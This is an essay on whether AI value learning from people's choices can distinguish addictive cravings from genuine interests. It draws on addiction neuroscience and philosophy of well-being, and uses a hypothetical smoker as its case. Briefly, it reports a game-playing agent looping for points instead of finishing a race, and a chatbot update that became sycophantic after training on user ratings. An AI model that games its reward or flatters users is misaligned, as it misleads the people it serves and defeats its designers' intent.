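# Whether learning from revealed preferences can tell addictive cravings from genuine interests

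## What it means to learn values from choices

In value learning, an AI system infers from data what people value and takes that as its goal, so its designers don't write the goal by hand. Most of the data consists of people's choices, such as what they buy, click on, watch to the end or turn down.

Addiction is a difficult case for this approach. A daily smoker chooses cigarettes as reliably as a keen amateur pianist chooses to play, so a system that learns only from choices has no obvious reason to treat the two habits differently. Most people would say that the smoker may be acting on a craving, a strong urge that can persist when the person neither enjoys the thing much nor judges it good, while the piano serves an interest, something good for the person whether or not she wants it at the moment. Whether a learning system could detect this difference depends partly on its data and partly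 on what the difference is, which is itself disputed.

### From choices to a reward function

Goals written by hand have a poor record. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners. The agent looped in circles, scored highly and never finished the race. *What is ambitious value learning?* sets out the case for learning the goal instead. Small errors in a written specification can do a lot of damage, while machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis among a vast number, so perhaps we could learn the specification from data about human behaviour. "Ambitious" refers to the hope that a system with the right account of what people care about could serve them better than they serve themselves.

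That hope is also why the smoker is a problem. A system that merely copied her would choose cigarettes as often as she does, but one that inferred that she values cigarettes, and was better than she is at getting them, would do her more harm than she does herself.

The idea that choices show what people value is older than AI. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through their purchases. If a shopper can afford either of two baskets of goods and takes the first, she has revealed that she prefers it. A revealed preference is a ranking of options inferred from a person's choices, on the assumption that people choose what they rank highest. The theory requires little beyond consistency. As long as the shopper's tastes stay the same, she may not take the second basket on another day when she can also afford the first. A smoker who always chooses cigarettes meets this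 requirement. Economists usually go further, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes. If someone's preferences obey certain axioms, economists can represent them with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and treat the person's choices as attempts to maximize that number.

AI researchers describe the same picture with three terms. A reward function assigns each situation and action a number for how good it is for the person. A policy is what she does in each situation. The planner is whatever turns her reward function into behaviour, including her biases and lapses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, relate the three as p(R) = π, meaning that the planner p takes the reward function R and produces the policy π. If someone wants to catch a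 train but misreads the timetable, her reward function ranks catching the train high and the misreading is part of her planner, but an observer sees only that she arrives at an empty platform.

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards along that equation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives rewards and learns a policy that earns a lot of them. In the inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the learner observes behaviour and infers the reward function. Ng and Russell assumed the behaviour was optimal, which fixes the planner. Copying the policy would be easier, but Armstrong and Mindermann list several reasons for wanting the reward function as well: the system may have to outperform the human, work in environments where nobody has observed the human, or be open to inspection.

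People are plainly not optimal, so most later work assumes something weaker. People choose the better option more often than the worse one, and more often still as the gap between them grows. For two options A and B the standard formula is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the reward and β, the rationality parameter, measures how reliably the person follows it. At β = 0 she might as well toss a coin, and as β grows she comes closer to taking the better option every time. With β at 1, an option that is better by one unit wins about 73 per cent of the time, and an option that is better by three units about 95 per cent. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out what this leaves out. Researchers typically fix β at a single value, so that every departure from the better option counts as random noise. A steady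 pull in one direction has no place in the model.

### Where choices already train systems

Inferring values from choices is ordinary commercial practice. YouTube says its recommendation system learns every day from more than 80 billion signals, including clicks, watch time, survey responses, shares, likes and dislikes. In an example quoted by Social Media Today, the company says that if a tennis fan watches 20 minutes of Wimbledon highlights and a few seconds of match analysis, "we can safely assume they found watching those highlights more valuable". This treats watch time as a revealed preference, and for tennis the inference is probably right. YouTube no longer relies on this inference without reservation. According to PPC Land, a YouTube director named Beaupré has said that the company does not want to assume that all time is valuable, and gave the example of a viewer who keeps watching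 a video for a payoff that never comes. YouTube uses surveys to distinguish satisfaction from time spent.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) reported in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that developers had largely dropped systems that draw on users' ratings, because ratings predicted behaviour less well. But if a recommender is judged by how well it predicts what people do next, cravings are very useful data because they predict behaviour well.

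Chatbots learn from a different kind of choice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, fitted to many such picks using the formula above, then scores the chatbot's answers during training. Training can also use users' reactions. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the updated model turned out sycophantic, or too eager to please. The company's early assessment, quoted by Willison (2025), was that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal.

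*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that clicks, comparisons, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can all be interpreted as approximately rational choices. For example, a person who switches off a robot could have let it run, so the robot can infer that she ranks stopping above whatever it was about to do. Besides the behaviour itself, the learner needs the set of options the person was choosing from and a rule that translates each option into something the reward function can score. The learner often has to guess the set of options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference.

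### Mara

A hypothetical person, Mara, illustrates the difficulty. She smokes and plays the piano every day. Both take about the same time and money, and she is irritable when she misses either. But she buys her cigarettes by the single pack and asks her partner to hide them, while she does nothing like this with the piano.

Suppose a learner records 100 occasions on which Mara could have lit a cigarette, and she lit one on 95 of them. Using the formula with β set to 1, the learner infers that the reward for smoking is about 2.9 units higher than for not smoking (the natural logarithm of 95/5). If Mara spends 95 of 100 free evenings at the piano, the learner infers the same 2.9-unit lead for playing. In both cases it treats the five exceptions as noise. But if Mara smokes against her own judgement, she acted as she intended only on the five occasions when she didn't smoke. More observations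 of the same pattern would only make the learner more confident in the wrong value. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes distort this kind of inference, and they prove the much more general result that behaviour alone cannot determine both the reward function and the planner.

One could give less weight to choices that look like mistakes. Horter and colleagues do this for chatbot training. A language model estimates how likely it is that an annotator's pick reflects a cognitive bias, and the higher the estimate, the lower the β for that pick. When simulated annotators favoured the biased answer over the correct one three times out of four, models trained with this correction were still more likely to choose the unbiased answer than models trained without it. But the test questions have right answers. In the Linda problem, for example, people judge that a woman is more likely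 to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because the first group is part of the second. There is no such right answer for Mara's cigarettes, so somebody has to decide first that the smoking is a mistake and the piano is not. This is an example of what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, an assumption about what counts as good or rational for a person that cannot be learned from observing her behaviour.

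A learner that observed more of Mara's life would at least detect the single packs and the hiding place. Those are choices too, and they seem to be choices against smoking. Their meaning depends on why she smokes, and at least four explanations fit everything described so far.

1. She likes it. Smoking is one of the pleasures of her day and she thinks it worth the price. The single packs and the hiding are rationing, because she enjoys six cigarettes more than twenty. Someone who wanted to help would see that she has cigarettes she enjoys, or find her the same pleasure at less risk.
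2. She craves it against her interest. The pull is strong and the pleasure slight (addiction researchers distinguish wanting from liking), and she would be better off without it. She has the packs hidden because she knows the pull will come back. Help here means obstacles, and holding to the morning's request when she asks for the pack at midnight.
3. She accepted the habit with open eyes. She weighed the risks years ago and counts smoking as part of the life she has chosen, within a limit she has also chosen. Help is mostly restraint: keep to her limit, answer if she asks about the risks, and do not campaign.
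4. She smokes to stop withdrawal. Each cigarette relieves a discomfort that the last one left behind, and if the discomfort went away she would not miss the smoking. Help is medical, perhaps nicotine in another form and in shrinking doses. Obstacles alone would just leave her miserable.

These accounts can overlap. A smoker in withdrawal can also crave cigarettes for other reasons, and many people like something they wish they could stop. But the right way to help still depends on which account applies. Sending a smoker a carton of cigarettes would be kind if she simply likes smoking, but it would undermine her if she is fighting a craving. If she smokes to stop withdrawal, the carton would bring relief tonight, and the same discomfort would return tomorrow. The learner, with its estimate of 2.9, would send the carton in all three cases.

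The withdrawal account also shows why the set of options matters. If the learner assumes Mara is choosing between a cigarette and a calm evening without one, her record makes smoking look very good. If the real alternative was an evening of withdrawal, her record shows only that smoking is better than withdrawal.

### What the system could aim at

Even a system that had the right account of Mara's smoking would still need a target. Gabriel distinguishes six things designers might align an AI system with, and these differ in her case.

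- Instructions: the system does what Mara tells it to do. It hides the cigarettes when she asks in the morning and fetches them when she asks at night.
- Expressed intentions: it does what she means. It understands that the morning's request was aimed at the one she would make at night.
- Revealed preferences: it does what her behaviour shows she prefers, and keeps her in cigarettes and sheet music.
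- Ideal preferences: it does what she would want if she were rational and informed.
- Interests: it does what is best for her, objectively speaking.
- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that.

Telling cravings from genuine interests means inferring a person's interests from her revealed preferences. Gabriel lists addiction among the reasons people prefer things that harm them. Ideal preferences may not match her interests either, because Gabriel raises David Hume's objection that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any end, including a self-destructive one. A perfectly informed Mara might go on smoking. Aiming directly at her interests requires knowing what they are, and theories of well-being disagree about whether anything is good for a person apart from what she prefers. The interests Gabriel lists include both health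 and autonomy, which conflict if Mara took up smoking knowing the risks.

Few writers on alignment now defend revealed preferences as a sufficient target. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus against relying on them, because preferences can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adapted to bad circumstances. Practice has changed less, however. According to Li's *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026), most systems deployed at scale are built on the explicit or implicit assumption that a system that acts in line with people's preferences also acts in line with their values.

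The question of whether a learner can tell Mara's smoking from her piano playing therefore has three parts. The first is whether the difference between a craving and an interest lies in her brain, in how well her life goes, or in which of her desires she stands behind. The second is whether the data show that difference, either in her choices alone or with the help of her ratings, the limits she sets herself, and what happens when she stops for a while. The third is what a system should do about it, particularly when it is unsure which account of the difference is true, or when what Mara wants at midnight conflicts with what she wants in the morning.

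## What makes a desire an addictive craving

Mara's wish for a cigarette and her wish to play the piano might differ in how the wanting works. A craving can outlast enjoyment and approval, but it may also come with both. A new smoker may crave cigarettes, love them and see nothing wrong with them. Her urge is a craving because it would continue even if she stopped enjoying cigarettes and came to disapprove of them.

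Four other things look much the same to an observer, and each can occur without a craving.

- A strong taste. Someone who adores oysters eats two dozen when she gets the chance, then doesn't think about them until her next holiday.
- A habit. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie was once telling a visitor how well eating an apple kept him from smoking, when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, retell the story to illustrate habit in the strict sense, an action that a familiar situation sets off while attention is elsewhere.
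- Ordinary weakness of will. A man who means to leave a party at eleven stays until two, against his own judgement. He enjoys himself, and on Monday nothing draws him back.
- Physical dependence. A patient who has taken morphine for weeks after an operation may sweat and shake when it stops, and have no wish for it once the shaking has passed. By a figure that Robinson and Berridge cite, fewer than 4 per cent of people whose doctors prescribe opioids for pain develop problematic use.

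A craving can also come without any of these. A former cocaine user, months out of treatment, passes the flat where he used to buy and feels an intense urge to use. His withdrawal ended long ago, he has no routine left, and he doesn't expect to enjoy the drug much. He also keeps walking, so his will has not failed.

### Wanting and liking

For much of the twentieth century, researchers would have struggled to explain this man, because they thought that people start taking drugs for pleasure and continue to escape withdrawal. Opponent-process theory made this idea precise by proposing that a drug produces a pleasant reaction followed by an unpleasant counter-reaction, which grows stronger and lasts longer with repeated use. If so, getting someone through withdrawal should cure him, but Robinson and Berridge point out that people commonly relapse months after detoxification. People also become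 addicted to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal.

The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed an alternative in 1993, incentive-sensitisation theory. The argument has three premises.

1. In vulnerable people, repeated and intermittent use of a drug sensitises the mesolimbic dopamine system, a set of pathways running forward from the midbrain. The same drug, or a cue for it, then produces a larger release of dopamine than before.
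2. This sensitisation lasts for months or years after the last dose.
3. Dopamine in this system produces wanting, especially in response to cues for a reward. It doesn't produce the pleasure of the reward, which is liking.

It follows that cues trigger more and more wanting as use goes on, whether liking falls or stays where it was. The system isn't always overactive. It overreacts to particular things, such as a lighter, a street corner or a vivid memory of using, so the urge comes in spurts, and stress or excitement can make a spurt stronger. (Economists have built a model of addiction on a similar idea, in which cues trigger mistaken choices.)

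"Wanting" is a technical term here, which *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* describes as a motivational state that may be conscious or unconscious and need not involve a goal. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge recount, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They reported that both buttons were worthless, and many insisted that they were sampling the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. A craving in the everyday sense is wanting that the person feels, whereas these users apparently wanted the cocaine without feeling that they wanted it.

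### Taking wanting and liking apart in rats

Researchers used to measure how much an animal liked a reward by whether the animal chose it, consumed it or worked for it. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, object that this works only if animals always want rewards exactly as much as they like them, which is also the assumption behind revealed preference.

Berridge and Robinson instead squirted a solution straight into each rat's mouth and scored its reactions on slow-motion video. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and gape and shake their heads at bitter quinine. Newborn humans make similar faces. The researchers injected rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons and analysed the twelve that refused all food throughout the tests. These rats would have starved next to a full dish, so the researchers fed them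 by tube. Yet they showed as many signs of pleasure at sugar as healthy rats did, and more when the solution was stronger.

Berridge and Robinson tested whether the dopamine-depleted rats' facial reactions were only reflexes, cut off from whatever evaluates a taste. They paired a new sweet taste with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After three pairings, the depleted rats reacted to the taste with disgust, just as healthy rats did. Diazepam, which makes food more palatable to healthy rats, also increased the depleted rats' signs of pleasure. So although the depleted rats wanted nothing, their liking still responded to experience and to drugs.

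The damage varied, however. On average the twelve rats had lost 90 per cent of the dopamine in one target region and 74 per cent in the other, and only three had lost more than 99 per cent in both. Those three behaved like the rest, but three is a small sample. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* (2024) describes contrary evidence from a different measure. Rats on a dopamine-blocking drug licked sugar water in shorter bursts, as rats also do when the sugar is weaker, which suggests that they enjoyed it less. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* gives a reason to trust facial reactions more than licking. A rat has to approach a spout and drink from it, so a loss of wanting alone could shorten the bursts. That seems right to me, though it doesn't prove that facial reactions capture everything about pleasure.

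Wanting can also rise without liking. When researchers stimulated a rat's lateral hypothalamus with an electrode, the rat ate avidly, but its reactions to the food were no more positive and if anything more negative. In later experiments that Robinson and Berridge review, researchers stimulated the amygdala whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave it mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks. The stimulated rats hovered over it, touched it repeatedly, and climbed a barrier to reach it, though nothing suggests that the shocks had become pleasant.

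*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Mike Robinson and Berridge, 2013) tested whether an urge has to be built up from past pleasure. The researchers taught twelve rats that when one metal lever slid out of the wall, a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea would follow. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever was followed by sugar and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state the animals had never been in. The next day they presented the salt lever without any salt. The rats went to it on its first appearance, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They still ignored the third lever.

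Robinson and Berridge explain this with a formula for how much a cue attracts an animal at a given moment:

attraction = r + log κ + γV

Here r is the value the animal has learned to associate with the cue, V is the value of what it expects to come later, γ reduces V for the delay, and κ (kappa) stands for the current state of the brain. When κ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the cue keeps its learned value. Suppose that value is −2 and the rat expects nothing later. If κ rises to 20, the attraction becomes about +1, and the rat approaches a lever it has only had reason to avoid. An observer who inferred the rat's past experience from its approach would wrongly conclude that the experience had been good.

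The salt experiment is weaker evidence about addiction than it may seem. Most of the rats showed signs of pleasure at the lever itself, and they liked the salt when they tasted it again, so wanting and liking rose together. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) adds that salt may be the only food that switches between punishment and reward depending on the state of the body. The rats' urge was also good for them, since their bodies were signalling a lack of sodium. A cue can therefore trigger a sudden urge that serves an interest. On this theory, the same mechanism in addiction responds to a drug that the person doesn't need.

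### The evidence in people

*Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* notes that wanting and liking usually rise and fall together in everyday life, with addiction as the best-known exception. This is why people's choices are usually a decent guide to what they enjoy.

Some human evidence comes from Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons. Patients with low dopamine rate the taste of sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they are too apathetic to seek them out. Some drugs for the disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and Robinson and Berridge cite an estimate that up to 45 per cent of patients on them may develop strong new urges, for instance to gamble, shop or binge on food. Other patients crave their medication and take far more than prescribed, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

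Robinson and Berridge's theory predicts that in addiction, wanting a drug outgrows liking it. A ten-year study of drinkers found this pattern. Those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Addicts can therefore still enjoy the drug, contrary to the popular picture. Robinson and Berridge think some addicts get no pleasure from it, but their theory doesn't require this, so a smoker who says she enjoys every cigarette could still be addicted.

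*Ketogenic diet reduces a neurobiological craving signature in inpatients* (2024) describes a small trial in hospital patients with alcohol use disorder. Over a few weeks, patients on a high-fat ketogenic diet reported a decline in wanting when they saw pictures of alcohol, and patients on a standard diet did not. Neither group changed its ratings of how pleasant the pictures were, so wanting fell in the ketogenic group without a change in liking. However, ratings of pictures may not reflect how much patients would enjoy a drink, and the difference between the diets on a general craving questionnaire was not statistically significant.

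Liking a drug does seem to matter at the start. *Initial Drug Sensitivity and Vulnerability to Substance Use Disorders* (2026) reports that people who find their first experiences of a drug pleasant are generally more likely to keep using it and to become dependent, though the link is stronger for some drugs than for others. So an observer could be right to infer a preference from someone's early choices but wrong to infer it later, even if her choices stay the same.

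Researchers still disagree about what dopamine does in addicted people. Nora Volkow and colleagues, whom Robinson and Berridge quote, argue that addiction weakens dopamine release and so dulls pleasure. Robinson and Berridge, who are defending their own theory, reply that the weakening may be a result of heavy use, and that the overreaction to drug cues often doesn't appear in laboratories because they contain nothing the person associates with drugs. Both sides agree that addicted people pursue drugs out of proportion to the pleasure they get.

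### Choice or compulsion

Other critics doubt that cravings compel anyone. The psychologist Gene Heyman, in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), cites large population surveys in which most people who had once been addicted no longer were, and most of those had stopped without treatment. They tended to stop when they had reasons to, such as a job or a family. In experiments by the neuroscientist Carl Hart and colleagues, regular users of crack cocaine who were offered either a dose or a small payment often took the payment, particularly when the dose was low. The philosopher Hanna Pickard argues that addicts keep a good deal of control and use drugs for reasons. For someone who is miserable and has few other sources of relief, the relief a drug brings may outweigh the harm.

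If these critics are right, an addict's choices do express preferences, but a learner has to be careful about which ones. On Pickard's view, a man who drinks to escape despair mainly prefers relief, and a good helper would look for other ways to provide it. Heyman thinks that addicts choose what is best at each moment, one dose at a time, and end up with a pattern of life that they wouldn't have chosen as a whole. A learner could then be right about every single choice and wrong about the life. (Some economists go further and model addiction as a plan that a rational person carries out.)

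Robinson and Berridge agree that many people who abuse drugs in their teens and twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties, and that addicts respond to incentives and often resist. But they reject the idea that compulsion has to work like the wind in Aristotle's example, which carries a man off without any contribution from him. They compare addiction to starvation. A starving person can refuse food for a while, and would probably refuse it at gunpoint, but hunger dominates his attention and his decisions. A compulsion of this kind, they write, "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it".

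This is a good answer to Hart's experiments. Both sides predict that a user will sometimes take the money, so we can't tell from that choice whether his other choices express what he values. Robinson and Berridge also note that cocaine craving is weaker in an unfamiliar or intimidating laboratory than where people normally use the drug.

Their answer to the recovery figures is less convincing. They suggest that many people who stop unaided never became strongly sensitised. That may be true, but without a separate measure of sensitisation, they come close to saying that anyone who manages to stop was never really addicted.

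Their view does explain why a long record of resistance can end in relapse. Suppose a recovering addict has a 98 per cent chance of resisting each urge, independent of the others. His chance of resisting 100 in a row is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 per cent. A learner given the first 60 refusals would infer a strong preference against the drug, but one lapse could then start a binge that seemed to show the opposite.

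In inverse reinforcement learning terms, these accounts put the craving in different parts of the model. For Pickard, much of the drug's attraction belongs in the reward function, because the drug does something for the person. Robinson and Berridge's account puts the excess wanting in the planner, as a distortion of how the person pursues what matters to her. Heyman's account also puts the fault in the planner, but as a narrow view of one's options. None of the three would have a learner treat 95 cigarettes out of 100 as a measure of how good smoking is for Mara.

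### Hard cases

The definition of craving should also work outside drug use. Robinson and Berridge designed their theory for drugs, but they now think some people with compulsive gambling, binge eating or compulsive sexual behaviour develop a similar overreaction to cues.

A song or a familiar coat in the street can set off a lover's longing, which then takes over the person's attention. While the relationship is happy, the longing comes with real pleasure and the lover is glad to feel it. After a bad separation, it may persist even though every meeting hurts and the lover thinks the relationship was a mistake. It then meets the definition of a craving. Whether it was a craving all along depends on whether it would always have persisted without the pleasure and the lover's approval, and nobody could have observed that while the relationship was happy.

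An athlete who feels compelled to train presents a similar problem. She runs further each year, feels restless on rest days and gives up evenings with friends. All of this is compatible with a deep interest in running. But if her doctor orders six weeks of rest after an injury, and she agrees that she needs it yet keeps running in secret, something other than her judgement is making her run.

A collector might buy stamps constantly and leave most of them in their envelopes. He clearly wants stamps more than he enjoys any particular one, and the uncertainty of the hunt may add to the wanting, since rats are more attracted to a cue that predicts a reward half the time than to one that always does. But he may care about completing the collection, in which case the unopened envelopes are weak evidence of a craving. We can't settle his case under the definition without knowing whether he would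 keep buying after he stopped caring.

The contented coffee drinker is easier to classify. He drinks three cups a day, enjoys them, gets a headache without them and sees no reason to stop. He has a taste, a habit and a mild physical dependence, but shows no sign of an urge that would outlast his enjoyment. However, he has never tried to give up coffee, so his history doesn't show whether he could.

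### What an observer could see

Frequent use is a poor sign of addiction. *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"* notes that many people use recreational drugs regularly, and that for the vast majority this raises no serious concerns. Robinson and Berridge (2000), in *The psychology and neurobiology of addiction*, look instead for drug use that crowds out most other activities and that the person cannot stop. A detailed enough record of someone's behaviour could show signs like these.

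Suppose that a learner has such a record for Mara, covering several years, her surroundings and her health. It might look like this.

| Mark | Smoking | Piano |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-dependence | She lights up after meals and when she sees others smoke | She sits down to play when she passes the open keyboard or hears a piece she knows |
| Escalation | From three cigarettes a day to fifteen | From twenty minutes a day to two hours |
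| Use despite harm | She smokes through a bad cough | She plays through a sore wrist |
| Crowding out | She leaves conversations to smoke | She turns down invitations to practise |
| Failed attempts to stop | Two, each lasting about a week | None, because she has never tried |

Mara's piano playing also shows the first four marks. A learner that counted them would classify her playing, and that of most serious musicians, as a probable addiction. The marks are ambiguous because a genuine interest can produce them too. A pianist plays for longer as she improves because there is more she can play, and people accept pain and missed parties for things they love.

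Failed attempts to stop are better evidence of a craving, because they show Mara continuing to do something she was trying to stop. But withdrawal could have caused both failures without any craving. The record lists no failed attempts to stop playing the piano, which could mean that she has no reason to stop or that she has never noticed she can't.

Incentive-sensitisation theory treats wanting that has outgrown liking as the central feature, but this doesn't appear in the table. To find it, someone would have to ask Mara how much she enjoys each cigarette and each hour at the piano, and compare her answers over the years with how strongly she felt drawn to them. Brain scans can measure how strongly a person reacts to cues, though the results depend on the setting. Her own reports could also be wrong, as were those of the cocaine users who thought they were pressing both buttons equally.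 Neither a scan nor a rating of pleasure would show whether she judges smoking to be good.

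## What makes something a person's interest

Even if a learner measured exactly how strongly Mara craves cigarettes, that measurement would not determine whether smoking is bad for her. That depends on what makes anything good or bad for a person, which philosophers study under the name "well-being". Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*, sorts the theories into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire theories, it is the life that best satisfies her desires. On objective list theories, some things are good for people and others bad, regardless of what they want.

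Value learning already relies on something close to a desire theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the usual approach to AI alignment "preferentist", a term from the philosophy of welfare, because it assumes that a system serves someone by satisfying her preferences.

### A drug that adds satisfied desires

The simplest desire theory measures how well a person's life goes by a sum. Each desire she satisfies adds to the sum in proportion to its strength, and each one she fails to satisfy subtracts from it. Parfit calls such theories summative and argues against them with a thought experiment about a drug.

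In one thought experiment, someone injects you with an addictive drug, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You have an ample free supply, so you can always satisfy it in time. The injections do you no harm and give you no pleasure, and the rest of your day goes on as before.

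1. On the summative theory, anything that increases your total of satisfied over unsatisfied desire makes your life better.
2. The drug gives you an extremely strong desire every morning, and you satisfy every one.
3. You also wish that you weren't an addict, and this wish goes unsatisfied. But it is weaker, because the addiction costs you little beyond the nuisance of carrying supplies.
4. So the drug increases your total, and the summative theory implies that it makes your life better.
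5. It doesn't make your life better. The summative theory is therefore false.

Suppose your desire each morning has a strength of 10 and your wish to be cured has a strength of 3 a day. Satisfying the first and frustrating the second puts you 7 points ahead each day, or 2,555 after a year. The theory therefore implies that a friend should have injected you sooner.

An obvious repair is to leave out any desire that you would prefer not to have. This would exclude the desire of Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants not to want the drug. Parfit rejects this repair. He thinks an experience is painful because you want it to stop. Someone in agony would prefer not to have that desire, since without it she wouldn't be in pain. If unwelcome desires don't count, her agony can't be bad for her, which is absurd.

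### Preferences about a life as a whole

Parfit himself suggests counting only global preferences, which are about a whole life or part of one considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict, and once addicted you would prefer to be cured. These preferences are global, while your desire for this morning's injection is local. Parfit sees no need to count that desire separately, because you took every such morning into account when you formed the global preference.

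On this theory, Mara's arrangements with her partner matter more than the number of cigarettes she smokes. If she asks him to hide her cigarettes because she doesn't want to be a smoker, smoking is bad for her, however much she wants the next one.

Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best"*, doubts that Parfit's definition of a global desire excludes the addict's desire for an injection. This morning's injection is also a part of your life, and you can consider it as a whole, so the desire for it seems to be global too. Parfit may mean that a desire counts only if no higher-order desire opposes it, but then his own objection about pain may apply to his view.

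It is also unclear why a global preference should outweigh stronger local ones. Heathwood imagines a person whose severe religious upbringing has left her with an aversion to innocent pleasures that she regularly enjoys. It would be best for her to lose the aversion, but if she can't, he thinks she does better to enjoy the pleasures and put up with it. This seems a more serious problem than how to define a global preference, since most people understand the difference between wanting a cigarette and wanting to be a smoker. Mara's wish not to be a smoker could come from a careful judgement about her life, or from shame that her parents taught her. A learner that always gave priority to the global preference would treat her wish the same way in both cases.

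Parfit's second argument for global preferences compares fifty superb years with an endless life that is barely worth living and contains a few small pleasures each day. If we add up desires, the endless life eventually comes out better, yet he would prefer the fifty years. Heathwood replies that a life twice as long as the fifty-year one and 95 per cent as good at each moment seems clearly better. A life twice as long again, with another small drop in quality, seems better than that. After 58 such steps, each day is only about a twentieth as good as at the start, but every step was an improvement. Someone who accepts each step and still prefers the fifty years has contradictory preferences.

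A further objection comes from a case of self-sacrifice in Heathwood's *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019). A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and you can divert it only onto yourself. You decide that five lives matter more than one, and you pull the lever. If the best outcome for you is the one you prefer overall, your death was in your interest. Adding up satisfied desires avoids this conclusion, because you can't satisfy any more desires once you're dead, but that approach has trouble with the addict.

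For both versions, we also have to decide which possible life's preferences to use. Parfit imagines that he stays at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regrets it. This doesn't show that he chose the better evening, because he might not have regretted the party either. He concludes that we have to compare how glad he would have been in each case. That comparison is hard for a learner to make, because it observes only the life that Mara actually leads. Even if she is content as a smoker, she might have been far more content if she had stopped.

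However, judging each life by the desires a person would have in it implies that a life could be better for you even if nothing about it appeals to you now. Heathwood describes a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a drug that will gradually make you want them. You would satisfy more of your desires in the new life than in your present one. Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for him, but he would still turn it down, and he doesn't think that would be irrational.

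### Wanting something that has no appeal

Heathwood resolves the addiction case by distinguishing two senses of the verb "want". He borrows an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, who longs for a country walk after a morning's work. A note arrives from a depressed acquaintance, and Gosling goes with a sinking heart to keep the man company. In one sense he must have wanted to make the visit, since he was free to take his walk instead, yet he can truthfully say that he didn't want to make it at all.

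You can want something in two senses. In the behavioural sense, you want something if you are disposed to try to get it, and what you want most is whatever you would choose. In the other sense, which Heathwood calls genuine attraction, the thing appeals to you and you tend to view the prospect of it with pleasure. Heathwood argues that only desires of genuine attraction affect how well your life goes.

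The philosopher Warren Quinn described a clear case of wanting without attraction. He imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off, though not to hear music or news. Quinn could not see how this state gave him any reason to turn on radios, and Heathwood adds that if he has no reason to do it, doing so doesn't benefit him either. Yet a record of his choices would show an unusually clear and consistent preference for turning on radios.

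Heathwood thinks that Parfit's addict is probably like the radio man. Nothing in the description suggests that the injections appeal to the addict, so he gains nothing by having them. But if the addict does look forward to the drug each morning and enjoys it, Heathwood accepts that the addiction benefits him, even if he wishes he didn't have it. The drug is harmless and always available, so giving it to someone is like introducing him to a new food that he comes to love. The man isn't an addict by the usual medical definition, because the drug causes him no trouble. It also doesn't matter that an injection caused the desire, since Heathwood argues in *The problem of defective desires* (Heathwood, 2005) that artificially aroused desires don't threaten a desire theory.

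In his 2020 guide, Heathwood doubts that Parfit's case is possible. It requires you to want the injection very much, know you are having it, keep wanting it throughout and feel no pleasure. Heathwood finds this hard to imagine, and it conflicts with Parfit's own view that an experience is pleasant if you want it while you are having it.

The rats that pursued an electrified rod without apparent pleasure make it easier to imagine wanting something without enjoying it. Heathwood could reply that they wanted the rod only in the behavioural sense. But the former cocaine user who passes his dealer's old flat is not much like the radio man, because the drug draws his attention. Heathwood describes attraction as combining this kind of pull with enthusiasm and pleasure. These usually occur together, but in addiction they may not. In a note, he suggests that attraction is the attitude that amounts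 to pleasure once you believe that you have the thing. By that standard, an urge counts only if giving in to it brings pleasure, and then it counts in full.

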